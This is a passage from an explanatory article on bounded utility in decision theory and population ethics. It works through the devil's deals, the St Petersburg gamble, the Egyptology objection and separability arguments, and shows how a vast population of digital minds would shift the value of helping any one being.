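# Bounded utility and large digital populations: how the value of helping one being comes to depend on how many others there are

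## What bounded utility is and why large digital populations put pressure on it

A bounded utility function assigns each outcome a value that never passes a fixed limit, however much good the outcome contains. Near the limit, each further good adds very little value. Philosophers who work on decision theory and population ethics study these functions because unbounded ones lead to strange choices when there is a tiny chance of an enormous amount of good. The subject also bears on digital minds, which are computer-based systems that have, or might have, welfare of their own, because they could one day exist in enormous numbers.

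Welfare means how well a being's life goes for that being. Its unit here is one good human life, so a life half as good counts as one half, and a life of misery counts below zero. Total welfare (W) is the sum over every being who ever lives. A utility function assigns a number, u(W), to each total. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, an agent should pick the option with the highest average u(W), weighting each outcome by its probability. Kosonen gives an example in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, a guest essay of 2025. Charity A saves one life for certain, and Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If utility is proportional to lives saved, B is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives and A is worth one, so the agent should pick B, although B will most likely save nobody.

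In that example, utility rises in a straight line without limit. A bounded function has to curve to stay within fixed limits. One convenient version is u(W) = W/(K + |W|), with K set at 10^12 good human lives. Both the formula and the value of K are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates. The function starts at zero and rises almost linearly while W is small compared with K. It reaches 0.09 at 10^11 lives and exactly 0.5 at 10^12, where W equals K, so K sets the scale. It then flattens, reaching 0.91 at 10^13 and 0.999 at 10^15, but never 1. For negative totals, it falls towards −1 in the same way.

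### The devil's deals

The main reason for wanting a ceiling on utility comes from a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). A dying person holds a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the chance by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 happy years. The last ticket is plainly worse than the first, even though each swap seemed an improvement.

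Beckstead and Thomas generalise this into a three-way choice. Any way of ranking risky prospects must have at least one of these features:

- Fanaticism, which they call recklessness: for any sure finite payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however tiny, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the sure thing.
- Timidity: however strictly one defines a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop for which no increase in the payoff's size can make up.
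- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the same steps as the story of the devil, starting from a sure payoff. If timidity is false, a big enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight cut in its probability. Finitely many slight cuts can bring the probability from 1 down to any positive figure, such as one in a trillion. If transitivity also holds, the prospect at the end of the chain is better than the one at the start, which is what fanaticism claims. Beckstead and Thomas leave the rejection of transitivity largely to others, so in practice the choice is between fanaticism and timidity.

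Under expected utility theory, being timid about a good is equivalent to putting an upper bound on its utility. If the outcome "nothing" has utility zero, a ticket that yields x with probability p has expected utility p·u(x). If u has no upper limit, then for any x, and any probabilities p and q with p the larger, some prize y has u(y) greater than (p/q)·u(x). Then q·u(y) exceeds p·u(x), so a big enough prize always makes up for the lower chance, and timidity is false. The same argument works when p is 1 and q is one in a trillion, so fanaticism is true. If u instead gets arbitrarily close to a limit L but never exceeds it, then for any p and any slightly smaller q, some payoff x has utility above (q/p)·L. Its expected utility p·u(x) is then greater than q·L, which no payoff at probability q can exceed, so timidity is true.

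If the devil's tickets give good lives instead of years, and the world is otherwise empty, the illustrative function shows at what point an agent stops trading one ticket for the next.

| Swaps made | Good lives promised | Chance of getting them | Utility if it works | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10^-12 | 10^-12 |
| 12 | 10^12 | 0.98807 | 0.50000 | 0.49403 |
| 14 | 10^14 | 0.98609 | 0.99010 | 0.97633 |
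| 15 | 10^15 | 0.98510 | 0.99900 | 0.98412 |
| 16 | 10^16 | 0.98412 | 0.99990 | 0.98402 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 × 10^-22 | almost 1 | about 2 × 10^-22 |

The agent makes fifteen swaps and declines the sixteenth. A larger sixteenth prize would not change that decision, because the prize on the current ticket already provides slightly more than 99.9% of the maximum utility, and the remaining gain is too small to make up for a 0.1% cut in the odds. The agent keeps a 98.5% chance of an excellent outcome, which is roughly what most people would want from a theory here.

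Timidity also has drawbacks. Francis, in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, grants that a person might reasonably stop trading years of their own life, but finds the same caution much harder to accept when the tickets save other people. Beckstead and Thomas give an example of such a raffle. Suppose a mechanism has a 10% chance of being triggered and then saves 1,000 lives. A redesign saves 10,000 lives but fails one time in a hundred, and when it fails it still saves 999. That is surely better. A further redesign saves 100,000, or 998 when it fails. After a thousand redesigns, the mechanism saves 10^1,003 people, or nobody when it fails. A timid theory, including any theory with a bound, must reject one of these redesigns at some point. With the illustrative function (again in an otherwise empty world), the first one rejected is the twenty-fourth, where going from 10^26 lives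 to 10^27 counts for less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing one life.

One might try to be timid without a bound by holding that goodness has no limit but that an agent should be cautious about gambling for more of it. In expected utility theory, though, caution is represented by a utility function that flattens as goodness increases, and this avoids fanaticism only if the function has an upper bound. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a leading rival, represents caution with a separate function r that adjusts the probabilities. As Beckstead and Thomas observe, a chance p of payoff y then scores r(p)·u(y), which still grows without limit if u does.

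Another proposal is to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. Which outcomes it ignores depends on how finely they are described. "Ten happy years" may be a likely outcome, while each exact way those years could go is very unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas repair the view by ignoring only the extreme ends of each prospect's range of outcomes. The repaired version changes abruptly at the threshold, so 10^80 lives at a probability just below it are no better than a single life at a probability just above it. A utility function that levels off smoothly towards a bound seems moderate by comparison.

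### The St Petersburg gamble

A second motive for a bound comes from an old puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, the player receives 2^n units. There is a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds exactly 1 to the expectation, and there are infinitely many possibilities, so the expectation is infinite. The prizes were originally money, and a player can avoid the paradox if extra money matters less and less to them. This does not help if the prizes are units of utility, and one can always construct such prizes when utility has no upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas trace this observation back at least to Karl Menger in 1934.

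An infinite expectation is odd, but it causes a more serious problem for choice. Every result the gamble can produce is finite, so the gamble is better than each of its own possible results. Suppose A and B are two independent plays of it. Whatever result B gives, the player would trade it for A, even though A is no better a gamble than B. Kosonen shows how this can lose the player money. She starts with a version of the gamble that gives one extra unit. Once she sees her result, she will pay $100 to exchange it for a fresh play of the ordinary game, which is worse than the version she started with. Foreseeing this, she pays $50 now to block the exchange, although she could have kept the better version for nothing. The problem is not limited to expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas build a similar gamble from fanaticism alone, by choosing each prize so large that a small chance of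 it beats getting the previous prize for certain.

A ceiling on utility makes the expected utility of the St Petersburg gamble finite. If the prizes are good lives and the world is otherwise empty, then under the illustrative function the gamble is worth about as much as 39 good lives for certain. Each possible outcome up to around the fortieth toss adds about the same amount to the expected utility. After that, the utility of the prizes approaches the ceiling while the odds keep halving, so each further outcome adds less.

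There are also more formal arguments for bounded utility. Kosonen notes that the usual axioms of expected utility theory typically require utility to be bounded. The forum essay *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relies on a result of the philosopher Vann McGee: an agent with unbounded utility can face an infinite series of bets that are each favourable but together guarantee a loss. A commenter replies that grouping the terms of −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 … in two ways also gives two different answers, and that this doesn't show there is a largest integer. The reply has some force, and no one will ever place infinitely many bets. The devil's deals are more troubling in practice because they need only finitely many trades.

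How much protection a bound gives depends on its height. Kosonen's most extreme charity offers a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 lives, and expected utility theory without a bound ranks it above saving one life for certain. With the illustrative function, that chance adds at most 10^-26 to expected utility, while saving one life for certain adds roughly 10^-12, so the certain option ranks far higher. But the same function still ranks a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten billion people above saving one person for certain, because ten billion lies on the nearly straight part of the curve. Kosonen warns that a very high bound can leave verdicts that feel fanatical. Critics in the comments on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* object that a bound low enough to matter in practice looks like insensitivity to numbers, while one far above anything achievable has no practical effect.

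### Digital minds

Digital minds make it less far-fetched that a population could grow large enough to reach the flat part of the curve. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, which covers simulated brains as well as AI systems. Such a system may still lack welfare. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the sentientist view, on which a being has welfare only if some of its experiences feel good or bad to it. Other theories of welfare count satisfied preferences, which a machine might have more easily.

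Digital populations could become very large because software is easy to copy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that humans take nine months to produce a baby, while a computer can duplicate a fully formed digital mind as soon as hardware is available to run it. If the copies earn more than the hardware costs, their owners have a reason to build more hardware, and the population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations would in centuries. Digital minds could also have more experiences in the same amount of time. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that a digital mind with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than a human one, and have thousands of years of experience in a calendar year. The median expert in Caviola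 and Saad's survey expected digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, though Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably favours people who take the prospect seriously.

How to count digital minds is less clear. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) takes up David Chalmers's question of how many subjects a single AI model supports, and on some answers there is one for every active conversation. The illustrations assume that there would be 10^11 good lives without digital minds and could be 10^15 with them.

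People still disagree sharply about whether any current AI system has welfare. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argues that we can no longer defensibly dismiss the possibility that the most advanced models are conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, holds that current systems have no experiences and cannot suffer, according to the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). The AI company Anthropic treats the question as open and has given some of its Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations. Sandle (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence conscious?*, reports that the philosopher Thomas Nagel rejects the idea of conscious chatbots. In Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026), Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher known for his work on animal minds, says today's models can be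 extraordinary at handling information without having even the beginnings of an inner life.

AI systems' statements about themselves do little to settle whether they are conscious, since they learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Chandaria and colleagues tried to make the disagreement explicit by combining the evidence with different degrees of confidence in different theories of consciousness. Their illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, and they stress that this spread reflects the assumptions used rather than measurements. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) therefore seems right, in *Unconscious by default?*, to call "of course AI is not conscious" and "probably already conscious" equally dubious.

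### The puzzle

People adopt a bound on utility so that enormous numbers cannot dominate their choices. But if utility depends on total welfare and has a ceiling, the value of helping anyone depends on how much welfare already exists. In the illustrative world of 10^11 good lives, adding another 10^11 raises utility by about 0.076. If that world also contains 10^15 good digital lives, the same addition raises utility by about 0.0000001, some 760,000 times less. This is true even though the new lives are just as good for those living them, and even if those beings never have any contact with the digital minds.

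Beckstead and Thomas find this very hard to believe. They argue that greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could not be a trivial achievement merely because a great many good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies. The Egyptology objection, a well-known version of this complaint, uses the ancient Egyptians instead of remote galaxies. Digital minds make the difficulty more acute because a large population of them could bring total value close to its upper bound, and helping any one of them would then add less value, just as helping anyone else would.

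## How the size of the background changes the value of a benefit

Splitting total welfare into two parts makes it easier to calculate how the value of a benefit depends on existing welfare. Background welfare, b, is all the welfare that a choice does not affect: the welfare of lives already over, lives too far away to reach, and future lives that will go the same way whatever the agent does. Affected welfare, x, is the rest. The total is then W = b + x, and a benefit of size x raises utility by u(b + x) − u(b). This calculation assumes that the agent knows b, which a real agent would have to guess.

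If x is small, the curve is almost straight between b and b + x, so the gain is about u'(b) times x, where u'(b) is the slope of the utility function at b. This slope is the marginal value of welfare, the utility that one more unit adds. A straight-line utility function has the same slope everywhere, so the size of the background doesn't affect the gain.

For the illustrative function, the slope at a positive background is K/(K + b)^2. The exact gain from a benefit x is

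K/(K + b) × x/(K + b + x),

which is close to Kx/(K + b)^2 as long as x is much smaller than K + b. Call the earlier world of 10^11 good lives the small world, and the same world with 10^15 good digital lives added the large world. One more good life adds about 8.3 × 10^-13 to utility in the small world and about 10^-18 in the large one. The digital population makes K + b about 910 times larger, and the slope falls with the square of that, so marginal value drops about 830,000-fold. The earlier figure of 760,000 was for an addition of 10^11 lives, which is large enough to move the world some way along the curve by itself. All these numbers depend on K. If K were 10^15 instead, the same digital population would cut marginal value only about fourfold.

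### The shape of the curve

Two functions with the same upper bound can give very different marginal values when the background is large. The exponential function 1 − exp(−W/K) also starts at zero with a slope of 1/K, and it also approaches 1 without reaching it. Its slope at b is exp(−b/K)/K. Every additional K lives divide this slope by e, about 2.72, so 10^15 digital lives divide it by e a thousand times, which reduces marginal value by a factor of about 10^434.

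The table compares five functions, all with K at 10^12 and all chosen purely as illustrations.

| Utility function for positive totals | Upper bound | Slope at background b | Fall in slope from the small world to the large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | none | 1 | none |
| log(1 + W/K) | none | 1/(K + b) | 910-fold |
| 1 − (K/(K + W))^0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × K^0.1/(K + b)^1.1 | 1,800-fold |
| W/(K + W) | 1 | K/(K + b)^2 | 830,000-fold |
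| 1 − exp(−W/K) | 1 | exp(−b/K)/K | about 10^434-fold |

The logarithm has no upper bound, but it still makes a life in the large world count for 910 times less. The value of a benefit therefore depends on the background whenever the utility function flattens, even if the function is unbounded.

A ceiling does force the slope to fall faster in the long run than the logarithm's does. Suppose the slope at every large b were at least c/b, for some fixed positive number c. Each doubling of the background would then add at least 0.69c to utility, and enough doublings would push utility past any ceiling. A bounded function's slope therefore cannot stay above any fixed positive multiple of 1/b. Within that limit, bounded functions can flatten at very different rates. The third function in the table flattens only slightly faster than the logarithm, but it doesn't reach half its upper bound until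 about 10^15 lives, so it starts to restrain large gambles much later.

The last two rows also differ in how much more good is possible in the large world. The illustrative function is about 0.001 below its ceiling there, which is as much utility as 1.2 billion additional lives would add at the small world's rate. The exponential function is about 10^-434 below its ceiling, so all the good that could still happen in the large world would add far less utility than one extra life adds in the small world. Someone who knows only that an agent's utility has a ceiling of 1 cannot tell which case applies.

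### Choices between certain benefits

Suppose an agent in the large world can give either ten units of welfare to some digital minds or one unit to a human, and either benefit is certain. The first adds about 10 × u'(b) and the second about 1 × u'(b). The ratio is 10 to 1, as it would be in the small world, because both gains have shrunk by the same factor of 830,000. The calculation does not depend on who receives the welfare, so a large digital population does not by itself make the agent favour humans over digital minds.

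The ratio does change for benefits large enough to move total welfare noticeably along the curve. In the small world, 10^12 extra good lives add only 5.7 times as much utility as 10^11, because the larger addition reaches the flatter part of the curve. In the large world, the ratio is 9.99. The larger benefit always adds more utility, since utility always rises with total welfare. A larger background makes the agent value big benefits more nearly in proportion to their size, which will matter a good deal for gambles.

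A larger background population reduces the weight of all these benefits against anything outside the welfare total. An agent may also care about keeping promises, respecting rights or pursuing projects of their own. Suppose the agent gives keeping a certain promise a fixed weight of 10^-9 on the utility scale. Breaking it is then worthwhile in the small world if that adds more than about 1,200 good lives, and in the large world only if it adds more than about a billion.

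Some commitments become impossible to outweigh in the large world. If the agent gives respect for a certain right a weight of 0.01, about 12 billion extra good lives would outweigh it in the small world. No number would be enough in the large world, because only 0.001 of utility remains below the ceiling. Under the exponential function, no number of extra lives in the large world could outweigh even the promise. The agent there would still rank welfare benefits sensibly against one another, but would let almost anything else take priority over them.

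This result holds only if the promise has the same weight as the background grows. If the agent instead counts kept promises as one more good inside the total that the function bounds, their value shrinks along with that of other goods, and the exchange rate between promises and benefits stays the same. The result also depends on why utility levels off. If value itself has a limit, extra welfare adds less value to a world already near that limit. If utility levels off only because the agent is cautious about risk, which Beckstead and Thomas treat as a separate possibility, the agent could weigh a promise against the full value of a sure benefit and use the utility function only for gambles. This approach has difficulty when the agent must choose between keeping a promise and taking a 50% chance of providing the benefit, because comparing the two requires a single scale.

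### Gambles

Under the illustrative function, the shrinkage no longer cancels out when the agent compares risky options. An example is a choice between a sure benefit of 10^6 good lives and a 10^-8 chance of 10^20 good lives.

| | Small world | Large world |
|---|---|---|
| Utility added by the sure benefit | 8.3 × 10^-7 | 1.0 × 10^-12 |
| Expected utility added by the gamble | 9.1 × 10^-9 | 1.0 × 10^-11 |
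| Gamble as a multiple of the sure benefit | 0.011 | 10 |

The agent takes the sure benefit in the small world, but in the large world it turns down a million good lives for a gamble that will almost certainly achieve nothing. The benefits and probabilities are the same in both cases, and only the number of lives unaffected by the choice differs.

The reversal follows from the formula for the exact gain, which is K/(K + b) multiplied by x/(K + b + x). The first factor is the same for every option, so it cannot alter a ranking. The second is the original utility function applied to x alone, with K + b in place of K. An agent with background b therefore ranks additions to welfare as if the world were empty and the scale were K + b. Adding the digital minds changes how the agent ranks gambles by raising this effective scale about 910-fold, from 1.1 × 10^12 in the small world to about 10^15 in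 the large one.

The sure benefit is tiny compared with the scale, so its value depends on the slope of the utility function, which is inversely proportional to the square of K + b. The jackpot is large enough to take utility almost to the ceiling in either world, so its value depends on the remaining distance to the ceiling, which is inversely proportional to K + b. The digital population therefore divides the value of the sure benefit by 830,000, but the value of the jackpot by only 910.

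So no prize of any size can beat a small sure benefit s unless its probability is greater than about s/(K + b). For a million good lives, the cut-off is about one in 1.1 million in the small world and one in a billion in the large world. The gamble's probability of one in a hundred million falls between these, so the agent refuses it in the small world and takes it in the large one. In the large world, the agent would take it even if the prize were only about 1.1 × 10^14 lives. An agent with no ceiling, who maximised expected welfare, would require just over 10^14.

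A larger background thus leads the agent to pursue long shots, which the bound was meant to prevent. The agent is still not fanatical in the strict sense, because for any given background some probabilities are too small for any prize to make up for them. But that threshold falls as the background grows. For any two gambles with finitely many possible results and different expected welfare, the agent prefers the one with more expected welfare whenever the background is large enough.

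The effect is milder in the two stories that motivated the bound. An agent who accepts the devil's tickets for good lives makes fifteen swaps in the small world and eighteen in the large one. The three extra swaps do little harm, because the agent still has a 98.2% chance of the prize after all eighteen. The St Petersburg gamble is worth about 39 good lives for certain in the small world and about 49 in the large one. The digital population raises the effective scale by a factor of about 1,000, so it changes a choice only if an increase of that size is enough to reverse it.

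Economists have studied the same behaviour in people who gamble with money. They measure aversion to small risks with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u''/u', which compares how fast the slope is falling with the slope itself. The coefficient is 2/(K + b) for the illustrative function, so it shrinks as the background grows, while for the exponential function it is 1/K at every background. A shrinking coefficient means people will pay less for insurance as they become richer. According to *Correspondence between Lifetime Minimum Wealth and Utility of Consumption*, John Pratt found this result intuitively pleasing in 1964 and thought it counterintuitive that the amount should stay the same.

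The analogy with money is imperfect because a rich investor can cover a loss out of her own wealth, while the people who would have had the million good lives cannot draw on the welfare of digital minds. The dispute over the Egyptology objection is partly about whether it is absurd for an agent to gamble more on these people's behalf because of that welfare.

Economists also classify preferences by how often they can flip as the background grows, which decreasing risk aversion alone does not determine. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) sets out this classification, which is based on work by Bell. Under a "zero-switch" rule, no change in background wealth reverses a choice between two gambles. Under a "one-switch" rule, a rising background can reverse the choice at most once. In the comparison of a sure 10^6 lives with a chance of 10^20, the illustrative function switches once, from the sure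 lives to the gamble, when b reaches about 9.9 × 10^13.

### Rules that ignore an independent background

The exponential function is a zero-switch rule. Maximising the expectation of 1 − exp(−W/K) is the same as minimising the expectation of exp(−W/K). If the total W is a fixed background b plus an amount x that depends on the choice, then exp(−W/K) equals exp(−b/K) × exp(−x/K). The first factor is the same positive number for every option, so it doesn't affect their order. The same holds if the background is uncertain, provided it is independent of everything the choice affects, because the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations.

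In the small world of the comparison above, an agent with the exponential function values the long shot 0.01 times as much as the sure million lives. This ratio is the same in the large world and with any other independent background. The agent therefore never comes to prefer the long shot, although in the large world both options are worth almost nothing compared with keeping a promise.

An exponential utility function is useful to economists, who often do not know how rich people are. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of estimating attitudes to risk from the insurance that households buy. With an exponential function, researchers can do this without knowing a household's prior wealth or the other risks it faces. Someone who does not know how many good lives the universe contains could use the function for the same reason.

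Very few other functions have this property. A classical theorem concerns agents who maximise expected utility and never prefer less to more. If adding a fixed amount to every outcome never changes how such an agent ranks gambles, the agent's utility function must have one of three forms, where a and r are positive and c is any constant:

- ax + c, a straight line
- −a·exp(−rx) + c, which is averse to risk and levels off at the top
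- a·exp(rx) + c, which seeks risk and levels off at the bottom

Harvey (1987), in *Special Conditions on Risk Attitudes*, credits the underlying condition to Pfanzagl, Pratt and Arrow, who introduced it in different forms. One direction of the theorem holds because adding a constant to wealth only rescales an exponential utility function, which doesn't change the choices it implies, as *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation* (2018) explains.

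Mu and colleagues prove a less familiar version of the other direction, starting from an agent whose rankings never change when an independent risk with an average of zero is added. If that risk is a fair bet that adds or removes one unit, the utility of an outcome x becomes the average of u(x + 1) and u(x − 1). This average must rank every gamble as u does, which is possible only if it equals α·u(x) + β for some constants α > 0 and β.

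On whole numbers, this equation leaves three cases. If α is 1, u rises in equal steps, which gives the straight line. If α is greater than 1, u combines a growing exponential with a shrinking one. Mu and colleagues use a lopsided bet, which adds two units with probability 1/3 and removes one with probability 2/3, to show that only one of the two exponentials can be present. If α is less than 1, u rises and falls like a wave, so the agent would sometimes prefer less to more. The same reasoning works for halves, thirds and every finer division, and because u never falls, the result extends to all numbers in between.

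None of the three permitted functions is bounded both above and below, since the straight line has no bounds and each exponential has only one. An agent who wants utility bounded on both sides must therefore accept that its ranking of some gambles will reverse when the welfare of beings those gambles don't affect changes.

The function 1 − exp(−W/K) stays between 0 and 1 only if total welfare is never negative. A large enough population of suffering beings would make the total negative, and utility would then fall exponentially. At a total of −10^15 good lives, utility is about −10^434. Even a 10^-400 chance of such a world would outweigh any good the agent could achieve, so fanaticism returns for bad outcomes. Joining the exponential to its mirror image at zero would give utility a lower bound. But the agent would then be risk-averse when the total was positive and risk-seeking when it was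 negative, so the background would again determine which gambles to take.

Giving up expected utility theory does not remove the difficulty. Mu and colleagues consider all continuous rules under which better odds of better results are never worse, and whose rankings don't change when a fixed amount or an independent zero-average risk is added to every option. Such a rule must score each gamble by its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that would be just as good. They prove that this score is always a weighted average of the scores that agents with exponential or linear utility would give, including the extreme cases of looking only at the worst or the best possible result. Every such rule is therefore fanatical in at least one direction. Any weight on risk-averse scores lets a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome dominate, any weight on risk-seeking scores does the same for wonderful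 outcomes, and any weight on the linear score does both.

Depending on the background creates a practical problem even when nobody is thinking about distant galaxies, because each decision-maker's background includes what everyone else achieves. Mu and colleagues discuss a bank where one employee chooses between futures contracts and another chooses insurance for the building. Each choice may look right by itself, even though a different pair of choices would have given the bank at least as good a chance of reaching every level of revenue and a better chance of reaching some. For agents who always want more, and whose preferences do not jump, Mu and colleagues show that this can be ruled out for all independent choices only if both follow the same background-proof rule. Two charities that each applied the illustrative function separately would therefore need to coordinate to be sure of avoiding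 such a result.

The exponential function's protection is also limited to backgrounds that are independent of the choice. Beckstead and Thomas describe a case in which another galaxy contains lives exactly when one of the agent's options would succeed. With illustrative numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that nature has favoured life. If it has, a distant galaxy holds 3 × 10^13 good lives, and the agent's first project would create a trillion times that many here. If it has not, the galaxy is empty and the first project would fail. The second project would create 3 × 10^13 lives, but only in a rare situation, with probability 10^-13, in which the galaxy is empty.

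In an otherwise empty world, an agent with the exponential function prefers the second project, even though the first offers a trillion times as many lives with five trillion times the probability. The first project succeeds only when the distant lives have already brought utility within 10^-13 of its upper bound, so it adds about 4.7 × 10^-14 to expected utility. The second adds about 10^-13, roughly twice as much. If the population of the galaxy were independent of both projects, the agent would strongly prefer the first.

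Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory implies a verdict of this kind in some case, as long as distant lives count in the same way as nearby ones. Uncertainty about digital minds can also make the choice depend on the background, because whether they have welfare affects both how large the background is and whether helping them does any good.

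## The Egyptology objection and the replies to it

Philosophers first used the ancient Egyptians to attack average utilitarianism, the view that a world is better the higher the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be worth 0.8 of a good life. If all other lives average 0.79, the child raises the average and, on this view, makes the world better. If archaeologists then discover that the Egyptians lived so well that the average is 0.81, the same child makes the world worse. It seems absurd that a couple should have to study Egyptology before deciding whether to have children. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, traces this objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and Derek Parfit in 1984.

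The objection concerns only people whom the choice does not affect. Wilkinson points out that if welfare includes satisfied preferences, whether to light a candle in a Roman general's tomb may depend on whether he wanted one. That dependence is easier to accept, because lighting a candle he wanted would make his life go better, so the choice affects him.

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson adopted such a requirement as an axiom, which they called independence of the utilities of the dead. Under this axiom, the ranking of two alternatives must not depend on how good the lives of the dead were. Wilkinson's version, separability for outcomes, covers distant galaxies as well as the past. Adding the same events to two outcomes must not change which is better. With a few further assumptions, this implies that outcomes rank by the sum of the values of their parts.

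A bounded function of total welfare passes this test because utility always rises with the total, and adding the same amount of welfare to two futures doesn't change which has more. One more good life therefore always makes the world better, however well the Egyptians lived, whereas under average utilitarianism it can make the world worse if they lived well enough.

Bounded utility creates problems when the options are risky. According to Wilkinson, Nick Beckstead gave an early argument of this kind in his 2013 dissertation, where he assumed the axioms of expected utility theory. He and Thomas drop that assumption in a later paper.

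### Lives in another galaxy

The earlier example of two projects and a distant galaxy follows a general pattern. Beckstead and Thomas compare three prospects whose results depend on two events that cannot both happen. The table gives the number of good lives in each case.

| Prospect | First event (probability p) | Second event (probability q) | Neither event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
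| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Option B gives n lives with probability p + q, and option C gives n + N lives with the slightly lower probability p. Timidity holds however small a drop in probability must be to count as slight, so there must be some n, p and q for which C is not better than B even though q is less than a trillionth of p and N is a trillion times n.

Suppose that the n lives in the first column, which appear in all three prospects, are in another galaxy that the agent cannot affect. Then A is what happens if the agent does nothing. Choosing B creates n lives with probability q, and choosing C creates N lives with probability p. C would create a trillion times as many lives as B, with at least a trillion times the probability, but it is still not better than B. The numbers of lives in the table have not changed, so anyone who values distant lives as much as nearby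 ones must keep the same ranking.

In the earlier example, n was 30K, and an agent with the exponential function preferred B because C succeeds only when the other galaxy has already brought utility almost to its bound. If q is p/10^12, the agent favours B by about ten to one. If a separate random event with the same probability p filled the other galaxy instead, the agent would favour C by about a trillion to one.

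An agent with the illustrative function W/(K + |W|) reaches the same verdict only in a much larger galaxy, because this function approaches its bound far more slowly. When n is 30K, the agent favours C by about 33 billion to one. It favours B by ten to one only when n is about 10^25 lives.

Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations of separability might be acceptable, so distant lives could sometimes make a difference. They object to the extreme violations that timidity requires.

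### From separability to fanaticism

The galaxy case relies on full separability, the principle that one option is better than another exactly when it would still be better with any background added to both, including an uncertain one. Many philosophers also accept stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some level. Stochastic dominance applies whether or not an agent maximises expected utility.

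Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, explains that the two principles together imply fanaticism. An earlier draft, Russell (2021), *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, contains a short proof that needs only simple arithmetic once numbers are filled in. For example, one option could be one good life for certain, and the other a 1% chance of 101 good lives. The background added to both is empty if the gamble wins and otherwise has an equal chance of containing any whole number of lives from 1 to 100.

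| Total lives, including the background | 1 | Each number from 2 to 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with the sure life | 1% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| Chance with the gamble | 0.99% | 0.99% | 1% |

The gamble has a slightly higher chance of the best total, a slightly lower chance of the worst, and the same chance of every other total. It is therefore better with this background, by stochastic dominance. Separability implies that it is also better without the background, so a 1% chance of 101 lives is better than one life for certain.

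The same construction works for any probability and any sure payoff. With a matching background of up to a trillion lives, for instance, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion and one lives must be better than one life for certain, and an agent with the illustrative function prefers the gamble by a tiny margin. In an otherwise empty world, the same agent values the sure life about twice as much as the gamble. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and rejects fanaticism must allow reversals like this one, and the argument allows the background lives to be in ancient Egypt.

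### The conflict between separability and dominance

The argument's two premises contradict each other if the number of good lives is all that matters. Russell proves this by adapting work by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, which Goodsell had already applied to population ethics.

Wilkinson presents the conflict with two games, H and T, that each begin with a coin toss. In game H, heads starts a St Petersburg gamble that creates 2, 4, 8 or more lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and tails creates nothing. In game T, tails starts the gamble and heads creates nothing. The two games offer the same chances of the same prizes, so they are equally good. Wilkinson then supposes that game H is also under way in a distant galaxy and depends on the same coin tosses.

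| Total lives | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with H here and H far away | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Chance with T here and H far away | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

With H in both galaxies, heads doubles every prize and tails leaves nothing. With T here instead, one of the two galaxies always gets a prize. The overall probabilities differ only in that T gives a 1/2 chance of two lives where H gives a 1/2 chance of none, so T is better by stochastic dominance. But H and T were equally good before the distant game was added, so separability implies that they still are.

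Russell keeps stochastic dominance. He argues that if one option is certain to turn out better than another, a standard that fails to rank it higher is useless as a guide to getting better outcomes. He also thinks it cannot matter morally which sequence of fair coin tosses decides a prize.

The remaining way to save full separability is to deny that only the number of lives matters. Russell offers a model that adds one bounded function for nearby welfare to another for distant welfare. Digital minds far away have no effect on the value of helping someone nearby, but it now matters where people live. Suppose both functions are the illustrative one, with 10^11 good lives nearby and 10^15 far away. No number of extra distant lives could then make up for losing about 1.2 billion nearby ones, because the distant part has only 0.001 of utility left to gain. Russell proves that full separability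 and stochastic dominance, along with some modest assumptions, rule out fanaticism. Full separability was supposed to establish fanaticism, so it now counts against it unless someone can justify a weaker version of the principle.

### Weaker forms of separability

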